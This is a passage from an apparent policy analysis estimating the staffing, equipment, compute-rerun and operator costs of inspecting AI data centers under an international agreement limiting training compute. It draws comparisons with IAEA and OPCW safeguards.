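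Over a year, the 300-site plan would open about 7,200 servers. By Shavit's formula, catching a forbidden training run of 10^27 FLOP takes 2,800 checks a year and catching one of 10^26 takes 28,000, so the plan has enough checks only for the higher limit. Five-minute checks would raise the total to about 230,000, close to the 283,000 needed for a 10^25 run, but they would count only if they also read the chip's log. Teams would still visit only 50 of the 300 sites each month, so a developer who finished a run and wiped the logs between visits would probably escape detection.

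These numbers fit a site with one main building. Oracle's campus in Abilene has about eight, each larger than the hypothetical site. One team that spent three working days in each building would be there for nearly five weeks, with only one person to watch all the loading docks.

The 1,000-site plan allots too much inspector time to small sites. Most of its sites would hold far fewer than 100,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 1,250 servers, and one person could scan and reconcile all of them in four days. A team of four staying three days would probably be enough. Visits of that size would cut the plan from 168,000 inspector-days to 80,000, which is still more than five times the IAEA's fieldwork.

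### From days to money

The table applies two rates from the IAEA's accounts, €5,000 per inspector-day for an existing agency and €13,300 for a new one. It lists the inspectors' pay and travel separately to show how much of each total goes directly to the visits. The pay column assumes €150,000 a year per inspector, including benefits.

| | Travel | Inspectors' pay | Total at €5,000 a day | Total at €13,300 a day |
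|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-site plan | €1.6 million | €5.8 million | €10 million | €27 million |
| 300-site plan | €9.4 million | €35 million | €60 million | €160 million |
| 1,000-site plan | €108 million | €485 million | €840 million | €2.2 billion |

At the OPCW's average of about €10,600 per inspector-day, which falls between the two rates, the 300-site plan would cost €127 million. The OPCW's cost for one extra inspection is much lower, at about €2,100 a day, but that figure doesn't apply to a new inspectorate, because the OPCW can probably make 31 more visits with inspectors it already employs, while the 300-site plan requires hiring 230 people.

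The estimates for the 100-site plan are the least reliable because an agency's fixed costs do not shrink with its workload. The plan would take 2,000 inspector-days, fewer than the roughly 3,150 that the OPCW's 210 industry inspections would take at 15 inspector-days each. The OPCW spends €33.2 million on verification, and a new agency with 40 inspectors would probably cost at least that much, which is more than the table's upper figure of €27 million.

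Inspectors' pay could rise above €150,000 if they need AI expertise. Inspectors who only count servers need about the same skills as a data center technician, but those who must judge whether a job log is genuine could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

### Flights, hotels and visas

For each inspector's trip, the travel column includes an assumed €2,500 for a flexible long-haul return ticket, €300 a night for lodging and meals, and €200 for visas and local transport. A five-day trip with four nights away costs €3,900, or €780 per inspector-day. This is plausible because it is below the ceiling of about €1,270 per field day that the IAEA's travel budget implies.

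Travel is at most about a sixth of the total cost, so cheaper flights would save little. The days lost to flying matter more, because a program whose teams spend two of every five days in transit needs about 67 percent more inspectors than one whose teams are based nearby.

Combining visits would save a modest amount of inspector time. A team that inspected three neighboring sites in one trip, with three days at each, would be away for 13 days, including a weekend, and use 52 inspector-days instead of the 60 needed for separate trips. Grouping all visits this way would cut the 300-site plan from 12,000 to 10,400 inspector-days and its travel bill from €9.4 million to about €5 million.

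Regional offices would save more. The IAEA already has some and plans to strengthen them, mainly so that inspections can continue during emergencies. If AI inspectors lived close enough to drive to every site, the 300-site plan would take 7,200 inspector-days, a 40 percent saving. Two or three offices in the United States and one or two in China might cover most of the large sites, although some would still require a flight.

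Nearby staff would also make short-notice inspections possible, since no team can fly from Vienna to Texas on two hours' notice. Inspectors would need long-term, multiple-entry visas before the first visit, because waiting weeks for a visa would give the host that much warning.

Host governments can also make travel more difficult by rejecting inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, which the IAEA said had directly and seriously affected its work, especially at enrichment plants. A party to an AI agreement might similarly reject inspectors from a rival country. The agency would then need spare staff, because an American inspector whom China refused could not fill a gap there.

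Sending inspectors to dangerous places costs more. The IAEA's spending from voluntary contributions rose by €2.4 million in 2023, to €28.4 million, mainly because of the logistics of working in Ukraine. Few AI data centers are in war zones, so an AI inspectorate is less likely to face a similar cost, though it could in the Gulf.

### Inspectors who stay all year

Some proposals would keep inspectors at the largest sites continuously. Having two on duty for only one shift a day, every day of the year, takes 730 inspector-days per site. At that rate, 20 sites would take 14,600 inspector-days, slightly more than the IAEA's entire field effort in 2023, and 100 sites would take 73,000, about five times the IAEA's effort.

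Resident inspectors look much less expensive per day than visiting ones. An inspector who lives near the site and works there about 220 days a year spends four times as many days in the field as a typical IAEA inspector. Filling two posts every day of the year would take about 3.3 people. If each cost €200,000 a year, including €50,000 for housing and regular rotation, a site would cost about €660,000. Twenty sites would need 66 people and about €13 million, plus support from headquarters. At the rates in the table above, the same 14,600 days would cost €73 million to €194 million, but those rates reflect inspectors who spend most of the year away from the field.

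One visit by four people costs about €73,000 in pay and travel, so two resident inspectors become cheaper once a site needs more than about nine visits a year. If training and leave kept the residents away from the site for another quarter of their working time, the break-even point would be about 12 visits a year.

Without reliable logs, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents might need 30 visits a year. These would cost about €2.2 million, more than three times as much as two resident inspectors. An agreement with a low training limit and no reliable logs should therefore use resident inspectors at its largest sites. Placing two at each of the world's five largest sites would take 3,650 inspector-days a year and about 17 people.

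Residents have disadvantages that do not appear in these figures. They may become friendly with the people they inspect, which is why the estimate includes money for rotation. There would also be two outsiders in the building every day, which a host might find harder to accept than a few short visits.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the 300-site plan's 12,000 inspector-days and changes one input at a time.

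| Input changed | Range | Inspector-days per year | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 100 to 1,000 | 4,000 to 40,000 | 10 |
| Visits to each site | 1 to 4 | 6,000 to 24,000 | 4 |
| Team size | 2 to 6 | 6,000 to 18,000 | 3 |
| Days on site | 1 to 5 | 7,200 to 16,800 | 2.3 |
| Travel days | 0 to 2 | 7,200 to 12,000 | 1.7 |

The number of sites makes the largest difference over these ranges, followed by the number of visits per site. Together they account for a factor of 40 in the 84-fold gap between the 100-site and 1,000-site plans, and larger teams and longer stays account for the remaining factor of 2.1. Using €13,300 per inspector-day instead of €5,000 multiplies the cost by 2.7.

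The number of visits per site could affect the workload even more than the number of sites, since sites could be visited more than four times a year. Thirty visits to each of 300 sites would take 180,000 inspector-days, more than the 1,000-site plan. Spending on logs that persist between visits could therefore save far more than spending on faster audits, provided the host cannot alter the logs.

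Some of the inputs also depend on each other. If inspectors visit half as often but have to open 50 servers each time instead of 12, the 300-site plan takes slightly more inspector-days than before.

### Work that the totals omit

The inspector-days exclude headquarters work. The higher cost rate includes some, because the IAEA's average covers its analysts and laboratories, but AI inspections might need a different amount. An AI inspectorate would evaluate fewer countries but process many more records. If the world's 37 million H100-equivalents were all single chips and operators replaced a fifth of them each year, the agency would have to remove about 20,000 chips a day from its list and add at least as many. Software could match nearly all of them with sales and shipping records. If one removal in 10,000 took an analyst a day to resolve, those cases would still take about 740 working days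 a year.

The estimate also leaves out interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective and note their strong precedents. Ten two-hour interviews, with two inspectors at each, would take five inspector-days, more than the four the team has for chips.

The totals also cover only working data centers, although chips can go missing before they arrive or after they leave. Baker's outline of a full system includes inspections at chip factories, storage sites and the places that destroy old chips, and possibly round-the-clock checks of everything that leaves the factories. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, four of the main chip manufacturers, each reported fewer than 20 modern plants when Baker was writing in 2023. Two inspectors on duty every day at ten of these plants would take 7,300 inspector-days a year, more than half of what the 300-site plan needs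 for all its data centers.

Checking what the chips computed could cost more than everything else. To re-run 0.1 percent of the work done by 37 million H100-equivalents, the inspectorate would need about 37,000 H100-equivalents of its own, running constantly. At $34,000 each, they would cost about $1.3 billion, not including the building and electricity. A smaller sample would be cheaper, and so would limits on network connections, which inspectors could check during an ordinary visit.

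## What equipment would inspectors need, and what would it cost?

Equipping a site of 100,000 chips with instruments that already exist, mainly seals, cameras and power meters, would cost very roughly €1.3 million. Maintaining and replacing them would add about €250,000 a year. Instruments that could show what the chips have computed are still in development, and most have no price.

### What inspectors could buy now

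To check that chips are present and stay in place, inspectors would need handheld readers for serial numbers, seals for the racks, cameras that the host cannot alter, and power meters separate from the operator's own.

The cameras need more protection than ordinary ones. The IAEA's cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering, run for long periods on their own batteries, and protect their images with three layers of cryptography. ACTi's *2025 Q4 Price List_USA* (2025) lists ordinary indoor security cameras at $277 to $363, so a sealed camera would cost more.

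The IAEA's reports on its equipment show that its safeguards department had about 55,600 registered items in mid-2025, which had cost over €259 million, or about €4,700 each. The reports don't give prices for individual cameras or seals, and the average includes laboratory instruments and computers, so a sealed camera could cost several times more or less.

Nuclear sites need few cameras. IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, an older page, counts 1,250 in 250 facilities, an average of five each. The imaginary 100,000-chip site might need 20 for its loading docks and exits alone. Watching the servers too would take about one camera per aisle, or about 125 if the site's 3,125 racks stand in rows of 25. The table also assumes a seal on the front and back door of every rack, a meter for every 2.5 megawatts of the site's 130, and a reader for each of four inspectors.

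| Item | Number | Assumed price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras at docks and exits | 20 | €4,700 | €94,000 |
| Cameras in the aisles | 125 | €4,700 | €588,000 |
| Power meters | 52 | €4,700 | €244,000 |
| Seals | 6,250 | €50 | €313,000 |
| Handheld readers | 4 | €4,700 | €19,000 |
| All | | | €1.26 million |

The seal price is a guess, and every €10 added to it raises the total by €62,500. The quantities are large compared with those in nuclear inspections. This one site would use more than a tenth as many cameras as the IAEA maintained worldwide in 2023, and about a quarter as many seals as it checked that year. Equipping 300 such sites would cost about €380 million, more than the IAEA paid for everything on its register.

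The IAEA's 2026 instruments budget of €25 million is about a tenth of what its registered equipment cost. The agency reviews how long its equipment lasts but doesn't report a replacement cycle. If the equipment lasts ten years, replacing it adds another tenth each year. At those rates, the equipment for this site would cost about €250,000 a year.

The IAEA doesn't give a separate price for data transmission either, but the connection should be cheap. If each of the 145 cameras sent a 100-kilobyte image every ten seconds, the site would send about 1.5 megabytes a second, which an ordinary business internet line can carry. Persuading the operator to let encrypted images leave the building is harder.

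Power meters are ready only for rough checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as ready to deploy now for detecting large-scale computing, but notes that no published study reports their false-alarm rate.

### How an unbroken seal saves work

The more seals are still intact at the next visit, the less recounting inspectors have to do. Suppose a team opens 45 servers on its first visit, finds no dummies and seals every rack. Over the next six months, the host replaces 5 percent of the servers, or 625, with dummies. Those dummies must all be in racks with broken seals.

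Honest operators also break seals to replace faulty parts. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, the site would replace 450 chips annually, which means opening a little over one rack a day. After six months, about 220 racks would have broken seals. They hold 880 servers, so 71 percent of those servers would be dummies. Inspectors would have a better than 90 percent chance of catching the host by opening two of the 880 servers. If the racks had never been sealed, they would need to open 45 servers for the same chance.

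But faults could be far more frequent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, taken from Meta's record of training its Llama 3 model. At 100,000 chips, that is 48 failures a day. Many would not require anyone to open a rack, but if they all did, only 6 percent of the racks would still be sealed after six months. Inspectors would then need to open about 42 servers, almost as many as without seals.

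The table compares the two cases over a year with two visits. It uses the earlier estimate that a visit takes 44 inspector-days if the team opens 50 servers and 20 inspector-days if it opens 12. It also assumes that somebody spends two minutes reviewing footage of each opening, and that a technician joins each visit to repair equipment.

| Per site per year | One rack opened a day | 48 racks opened a day |
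|---|---|---|
| Racks still sealed after six months | 93% | 6% |
| Inspector-days saved | 48 | About 0 |
| Days spent reviewing footage | 2 | 73 |
| Technician-days for repairs | 10 | 10 |
| Net days saved | 36 | −83 |

At €5,000 to €13,300 a day, 36 days are worth €180,000 to €480,000, and the equipment costs about €250,000 a year. Sealing every rack might therefore pay for itself if faults are rare, but if operators opened 48 racks a day, the replacement seals alone would cost almost €900,000 a year.

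Watching the exits with cameras would cost much less than posting inspectors there. Keeping one inspector at a single door around the clock takes 1,095 shifts a year, or about five people, who would cost €1 million a year at the €200,000 assumed for each resident staff member. Twenty cameras would cost €94,000 up front and about €19,000 a year after that. They would also save the two inspector-days that a visiting team spends watching the loading dock.

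Seals and cameras cannot fully replace counting. Richter (2008) explains in *Containment and Surveillance* that at nuclear sites they can only indicate a possible diversion, and that they complement the accounting of material. Similarly, a camera at a data center would record a crate leaving but not its contents, so someone would still have to check the chips inside against the operator's records.

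### Who uses remote monitoring

Past treaties suggest that the choice between instruments and people depends partly on who does the inspecting. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyzes 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. International institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. The paper, written for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, concludes that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backstop.

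This correlation does not show that instruments saved money. A permanent agency can maintain a network of cameras for decades, which may be why institutions use them more. Many two-party treaties also date from the Cold War, when remote monitoring was harder. But the pattern matters for an agreement between the United States and China, since 95 percent of the two-party treaties in the dataset relied on the parties' own inspectors. If the two countries did the same, they might need many more people than an international agency would.

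Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If all thirty were there year-round, they worked about 11,000 inspector-days a year at that one factory, more than three quarters of the IAEA's fieldwork in 2023.

IAEA figures show no obvious fall in fieldwork as remote monitoring has spread. According to earlier figures reproduced by the American Nuclear Society, the agency monitored 137 facilities remotely and its inspectors spent 13,612 days in the field. By 2023 it monitored 165 facilities remotely, and field days had risen to 14,302. The number of sites under safeguards rose by about 4 percent over the same period, so the time per site hardly changed. It might have increased without remote monitoring, but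 we can't tell from these totals.

### Keeping the equipment working and trusted

A camera made by one side would be useless if the other suspected a hidden switch inside it. Each side could buy cameras from the same batch, take some apart at random and install the rest. By the sampling rule, dismantling 45 cameras gives a 90 percent chance of finding tampering that affects 5 percent of the batch. Both sides together would destroy 90 cameras, worth about €420,000 at the assumed price. This cost doesn't depend on the size of the batch, so one large purchase for many sites would be much cheaper per site than separate purchases.

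Inspectors would also need to check the seals. The IAEA used to send many of its metal seals back to headquarters to verify them, and is gradually replacing them with a type that inspectors can verify on the spot. The agency has also started using a new electronic seal, which was in eight facilities by mid-2025, and has finished designing a wireless version. A wireless seal on a rack could send an alert as soon as it was broken, so that a reviewer could look at the footage while the technician was still there.

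The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time, which it attributes to preventive maintenance and a design with spare capacity. Remote links also let headquarters notice a deteriorating device, so technicians could usually repair it during a planned inspection instead of making a special trip.

Funding for inspection equipment could be unreliable. The IAEA's regular budget alone pays for fieldwork and travel, but the agency increasingly relies on outside support to buy equipment, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2022). IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists new capabilities for surveillance cameras among 17 top priorities that need external help. The agency also expects that, from the late 2020s, the cost of replacing its equipment will exceed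 past contributions. An AI inspectorate that replaced inspectors with instruments would be more exposed to such a funding gap.

### Recording what enters and leaves the building

One proposed tool for checking what the chips computed is a network tap, which records the traffic on a data cable. Cankaya and colleagues would put a tap on every cable between the data center and the outside world.

The device would compute a hash of the passing data, a short code that changes if the data change. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Later, inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure cluster that would rerun the work. Neither side would need to trust the other's processors, because glass splitters would copy the light in the cables so that each side could check what the other's components were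 sending.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labor. Five engineers at €150,000 a year would cost €375,000 for six months. The paper gives no price for a full-size installation, but it suggests that hashing would be cheap. A site of 100,000 chips answering chatbot users would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, and a programmable chip costing $4,000 or less could hash that much using about an eighth of its circuits.

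Storage would cost more. In the worst case, the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of data for each year, which would fill 45,000 hard drives and cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the chips. The inspectors' hashes would fill another 7,100 drives, at about €3.6 million, but computing one hash for every hundred packets of data would cut that to about €36,000. These prices cover one copy on bare drives, without the servers to run them. But the worst case assumes very wasteful storage, and better data management could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude, according to the paper.

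The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the site would need, though commercial equipment already performs the individual steps at high speed. An operator could hide messages in the text that a model produces. In the worst case, the operator of a 200,000-chip site could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The taps also miss anything that stays inside the site, so a forbidden training run would leave no trace in the hashes until somebody sent out the results, and an employee could carry those out on a disk instead.

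Taps on the network links between chips would record the training itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that taps could be added to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. It lists both the taps and the software to analyze their data as unsolved problems. There is no published price, but if each chip has one network link, a site of 100,000 chips would need 100,000 taps, and every €100 in the price of a tap would add €10 million to the total cost.

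Another option is to build a meter into the chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed for debugging, and a determined host could probably falsify their readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Chip makers would initially pay for the development, and nobody has published a figure for its cost.

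### Rerunning a sample of the work

Hashes are useful only if inspectors can test some of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator has misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, however many records there are.

Larger violations take fewer checks to detect. A run of 10^24 operations would use 0.39 percent of the 100,000-chip site's 72 million monthly chip-hours, so about 600 checks would give a 90 percent chance of finding a false record. The table assumes the most expensive kind of check, in which the cluster repeats a ten-second step of a training job that occupied the whole site, using 278 chip-hours. It also assumes that chips cost $34,000 each and run continuously.

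| Run to be caught | Checks a month | Share of the site's work rerun | Chips in the secure cluster | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 600 | 0.23% | 230 | $7.8 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 59 | 0.02% | 23 | $780,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 0.002% | 2 | $70,000 |

In practice the cluster would need more than two chips, because the largest models would not fit in the memory of two. The estimate also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record, and that inspectors know from power meters or other sensors how many chip-hours the operator must account for.

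If the world's 37 million H100-equivalents were all in sites of this size, rerunning the same shares of work would take chips worth about $25 million to $2.9 billion. The earlier estimate of $1.3 billion for rerunning 0.1 percent of the world's work falls within this range.

Inspectors might be able to spend less by repeating only one server's part of each step. A single eight-chip server, which costs about $270,000, could then handle all 600 checks in under two hours. Inspectors would need a record of what each server sent and received, which taps between the chips could supply if they were built.

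The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, which also complicates reruns. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a large model's results repeatable. Exact repetition is still easiest on identical chips, so a secure cluster might need some of every chip model in use, and would need new ones whenever operators upgraded.

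*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small clusters that both sides could physically secure, but nobody has published a price for the secure building to house them. Guarding one around the clock with two people from each side would take about 20 staff, or €4 million a year at €200,000 each. For the two higher training limits, a year of guarding would cost more than the chips.

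## What would inspections cost the operators?

A routine visit would probably cost the host $46,000 to $82,000 in staff time, less than the €100,000 to €266,000 that the inspectorate would spend on it. Idle chips could add anything from a few hundred dollars to almost $2 million, depending mainly on whether opening a server stops a training job. (These comparisons treat a euro and a dollar as equal, which is close enough for figures this rough.)

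### Escorts, briefings and lawyers

The best evidence on staff time comes from American chemical plants that have hosted OPCW inspections. Plants must report the cost of each inspection to the US government within 90 days. In a 2025 filing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the average at $11,928, covering preparation, the visit and the paperwork afterwards. The government spent another $24,731 per inspection on its own escort team, including travel and equipment. Together these come to about $36,700, slightly more than the €31,000 or so that one extra inspection seems to cost the OPCW.

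The same filing estimates that plants spend 577 hours on each inspection. At the bureau's wage figure of $56.52 an hour, that would cost $32,600, nearly three times what the plants reported. The 577 hours come from mock inspections held before the American rules took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2016) gives the same number of hours, although plants then reported an average cost of only $7,218. The reported cost for 2025 implies about 211 hours, which is probably closer to the truth.

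A data center's staff might spend a similar amount of time on an inspection. Four escorts for a three-day visit would work 96 hours, and two technicians opening servers would work 48. A total of 211 to 577 hours would leave 67 to 433 for preparation and follow-up. At an assumed $100 an hour, the operator's staff would cost $21,000 to $58,000 per visit, and a government escort team like the American one would add $25,000.

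Much of the preparation for an inspection goes into protecting confidential information. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the government promises to protect only the information that a plant has identified as confidential, so lawyers and security staff have to go through records and floor plans before the inspectors arrive. The plant also has to check its declaration and prepare a briefing of up to three hours. If the owner refuses to admit the inspectors, the government asks for a warrant.

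Chemical plants get at least 48 hours' notice for most of these visits. A data center given two hours' notice would have to keep its briefing and records ready all year and have escorts on call, so the chemical figures may be too low for it.

Declarations take less time than visits. American companies spend about 3,700 hours a year on chemical declarations and related requests, or five hours per filing. A Federal Register notice estimates that reporting under the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to a country's nuclear activities, takes 500 respondents a total of 920 hours a year. AI companies would have to report far more changes, though their inventory software could handle most of the reporting.

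### What idle chips are worth

Rental prices give a rough value for lost computing. On November 28, 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rented for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table applies those prices to stoppages of different sizes.

| What stops | Chip-hours lost | Value with H100s | Value with B200s |
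|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-chip server for an hour | 8 | $24 | $76 |
| One 72-chip rack for a day | 1,728 | Not sold in this form | $16,500 |
| A 100,000-chip cluster for ten minutes | 16,667 | $49,000 | $159,000 |
| A 100,000-chip cluster for a day | 2.4 million | $7.1 million | $22.8 million |

The rack's time could be worth less than that. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists hourly prices of $4.31 to $6.22 per chip for the chips that Nvidia sells in 72-chip racks. At those prices, losing a rack for a day would cost $7,400 to $10,700. These appear to be the cheapest offers on the market.

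Prices also vary over time and with how people measure them. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In mid-October 2026, companies paid $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A chip that would have sat idle costs its owner nothing to inspect, whereas a company rushing to finish a model might value an hour well above the market price.

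### Why one missing server can stop 100,000 chips

Removing a server that is answering chatbot users loses only that server's output, because others can take over its traffic. Large training jobs, however, are usually synchronous, which means each chip works on its share of a step and then the chips combine their results to update the model. No chip can start the next step until the others have finished, so removing one server makes the rest wait.

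The job then has to restart. The operator finds a replacement server, reconnects all the chips and loads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting takes up to 10 minutes at Meta on about 100,000 chips. Reconnecting alone takes about 200 seconds at that scale, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 chips.

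Stalling the whole cluster costs far more than the inspected server's own downtime. A server that is out of service for 80 minutes loses about $31 of computing at H100 prices, while a ten-minute stall loses $49,000. If a team opened 12 servers one after another and each caused a restart, the visit would cost the operator $590,000, or $1.9 million with B200s.

Operators can avoid most of this loss, because they already have to cope with frequent hardware failures. Training Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was interrupted by 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, according to *MoFa* (2025). Scaled up to 100,000 chips, that rate gives the 48 failures a day used earlier to estimate broken seals. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a 32,000-chip job, which would mean about 29 a day at 100,000 chips, but they put the actual rate at that scale at one every 18 minutes,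 or 80 a day. With 80 failures a day and a ten-minute restart after each, the cluster would spend only 44 percent of its time training.

If two inspections a year each caused one restart, they would add two stoppages to the roughly 10,000 to 29,000 that would happen anyway. Even 24 restarts a year, one for each server opened, would take a total of four hours, or 0.05 percent of the year.

Meta keeps a few servers on standby so that a job doesn't have to wait up to five minutes for a new allocation. These servers could also replace ones that inspectors want to open. Reserving 12 extra servers all year just for inspections would be a mistake because it would cost about $2.5 million in lost rent.

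**Checkpoints.** An unexpected failure also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. If the operator saves one every 30 minutes, the average loss is 15 minutes of work. An inspection can avoid this loss because the operator can save a checkpoint just before removing the server. Reloading still takes time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, found that restarts used only 21.5 percent of the storage system's maximum reading speed, so some operators could shorten their restarts.

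Salpekar and colleagues also describe dividing the job into copies of thousands of chips each, so that a failure stops only the copy with the broken server. In a test on 98,000 chips, this reduced the stall from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. At H100 prices, the stall would cost about $15,000 instead of $49,000.

Inspections would cost operators least if inspectors waited for a failure to stop the training job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, holds back non-urgent changes to its training code until a fault has stopped the job. Inspectors could similarly choose 12 servers and let technicians remove them all the next time the job stopped. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the wait would average less than an hour. The inspectors must keep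 the chosen servers in sight, or the host could swap them during the wait.

Operators also often interrupt their own jobs. Of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months, 17.3 percent were deliberate restarts, mostly to change code or test a new setup. Despite all its interruptions, a job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97 percent of its time training.

A server damaged during inspection could be a more serious problem. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. If a faulty connection left by an inspection stopped a 100,000-chip job for an hour and a half, the operator would lose about $440,000. Operators would want to test each opened server before using it again, as ByteDance does with its standby machines.

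### Baker's comparison with nuclear plants

Baker compared nuclear and AI inspections by their number of visits and items and by their effect on world output. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4 percent of world output. If inspections stop each plant for two days a year, the loss is 0.4 percent × 2/365, or about 0.002 percent of world output.

For AI, Baker assumed that a violation needs 10,000 chips for a year, which means checking 0.023 percent of all chips annually, and that each check idles 100 chips for a day. That gives 0.023 percent × 100/365, or about 0.006 percent, three times the nuclear figure. Baker deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that AI chips produce all of world output.

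The two-day figure for nuclear plants is the weaker of the two downtime assumptions, and the actual nuclear loss could be higher or lower than the AI figure. Baker notes that inventories generally involve a shutdown, and an inventory at a large plant can take up to 14 days. If every plant stopped for 14 days, the loss would be 0.015 percent of world output, more than the AI figure. But power reactors have to shut down to refuel every year or two, and inspectors can count the fuel then, so the extra downtime at most of them could be close to zero.

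The 100-chip figure is more useful. A hundred chips idle for a day lose 2,400 chip-hours. If only the opened server stops, for 80 minutes, the loss is about 11 chip-hours, or 1/225 of that. If the check stalls a 100,000-chip job for ten minutes, the loss is 16,667 chip-hours, about seven times the 2,400. Baker's assumption roughly describes a case where opening one server idles a whole 72-chip rack for about a day.

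The pessimistic assumption about world output makes a much larger difference. At $2.95 an hour, the world's 37 million H100-equivalents would rent for about $960 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. The table shows the annual loss recalculated on that basis, using the earlier estimates of how many checks each training limit requires.

| Violation to be caught | Checks a year | Only the server stops | 100 chips stop for a day | A 100,000-chip job stalls |
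|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for a year | 8,500 | $0.3 million | $60 million | $420 million |
| Run of 10^25 FLOP | 283,000 | $9 million | $2 billion | $14 billion |
| Run of 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 million | $88 million | $20 billion | $138 billion |

Baker's own case falls to $60 million, or 0.00005 percent of world output, compared with about $2.6 billion, or 0.002 percent, for nuclear plants. Baker's conclusion that AI inspections would be affordable therefore holds easily for high training limits. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it holds only if inspectors can check a server without stopping the machines around it. The bottom right figure is an extreme case, because most servers are not part of a job that large and operators could do many checks during one pause.

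If nuclear plants really lose $2.6 billion a year, they bear most of the cost of safeguards, because that is about 14 times what the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2023.

### The secrecy objection

Operators may worry more about their secrets than about lost time. A visitor could learn how a company arranges its network and cooling, how many chips it uses for each job, and perhaps who its customers are. In the worst case, somebody could connect a device to a server and copy or sabotage a model. Baker expects chip users to oppose inspections because they fear spying and sabotage.

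Nobody has published an estimate of how likely a leak would be, but even a small chance could account for most of the cost to operators. Renting 100,000 B200s for 90 days costs about $2 billion. If a visit had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a model trained on them to a competitor, and the leak destroyed the model's value, the expected loss would be about $200,000, roughly what the inspectorate spends on the visit.

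Baker argues that states accepted similar risks in nuclear arms control. Almost all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker thinks that if researchers find ways to check chips without revealing what the chips are computing, the remaining worry would be that inspectors are physically close to secrets, which nuclear states tolerated. Those methods are not ready, however. Baker also conceded that states would probably accept a smaller burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority when the paper came out in 2023.

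The chemical industry relies on simpler precautions. American officials escort the inspectors throughout, and OPCW staff who handle confidential business information need security clearances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's handbook suggests covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers, blacking out irrelevant parts of records, and planning routes that avoid sensitive areas. Most of these precautions are cheap, but covering all 3,125 racks at a site with 100,000 H100s would take about 520 hours at ten minutes each, nearly as much time as the bureau estimates for an entire chemical inspection.

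Covers cause a problem at data centers that they do not cause at most chemical plants, because a cover that hides a rack's wiring can also hide undeclared chips. A compromise would be to let inspectors pick racks at random and uncover only those. The handbook recommends something similar, "random and selective access". By the sampling rule, uncovering 45 racks would be enough to give inspectors a 90 percent chance of catching a host that was hiding something in 5 percent of its racks.

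Some sites would be hard to open to inspectors even on those terms. Scher and Thiergart note that a rule covering every medium or large data center could include those that run a government's classified networks. Tracking only AI chips, as they prefer, would spare many of these sites, since more than 80 percent of data center power goes to other uses. But AI chips often share buildings with ordinary ones. Scher and colleagues want states to avoid mixed sites, though they say separating the chips might be more inconvenient than monitoring a mixed building. A company that had to move its chips would pay for the move before the first inspection.

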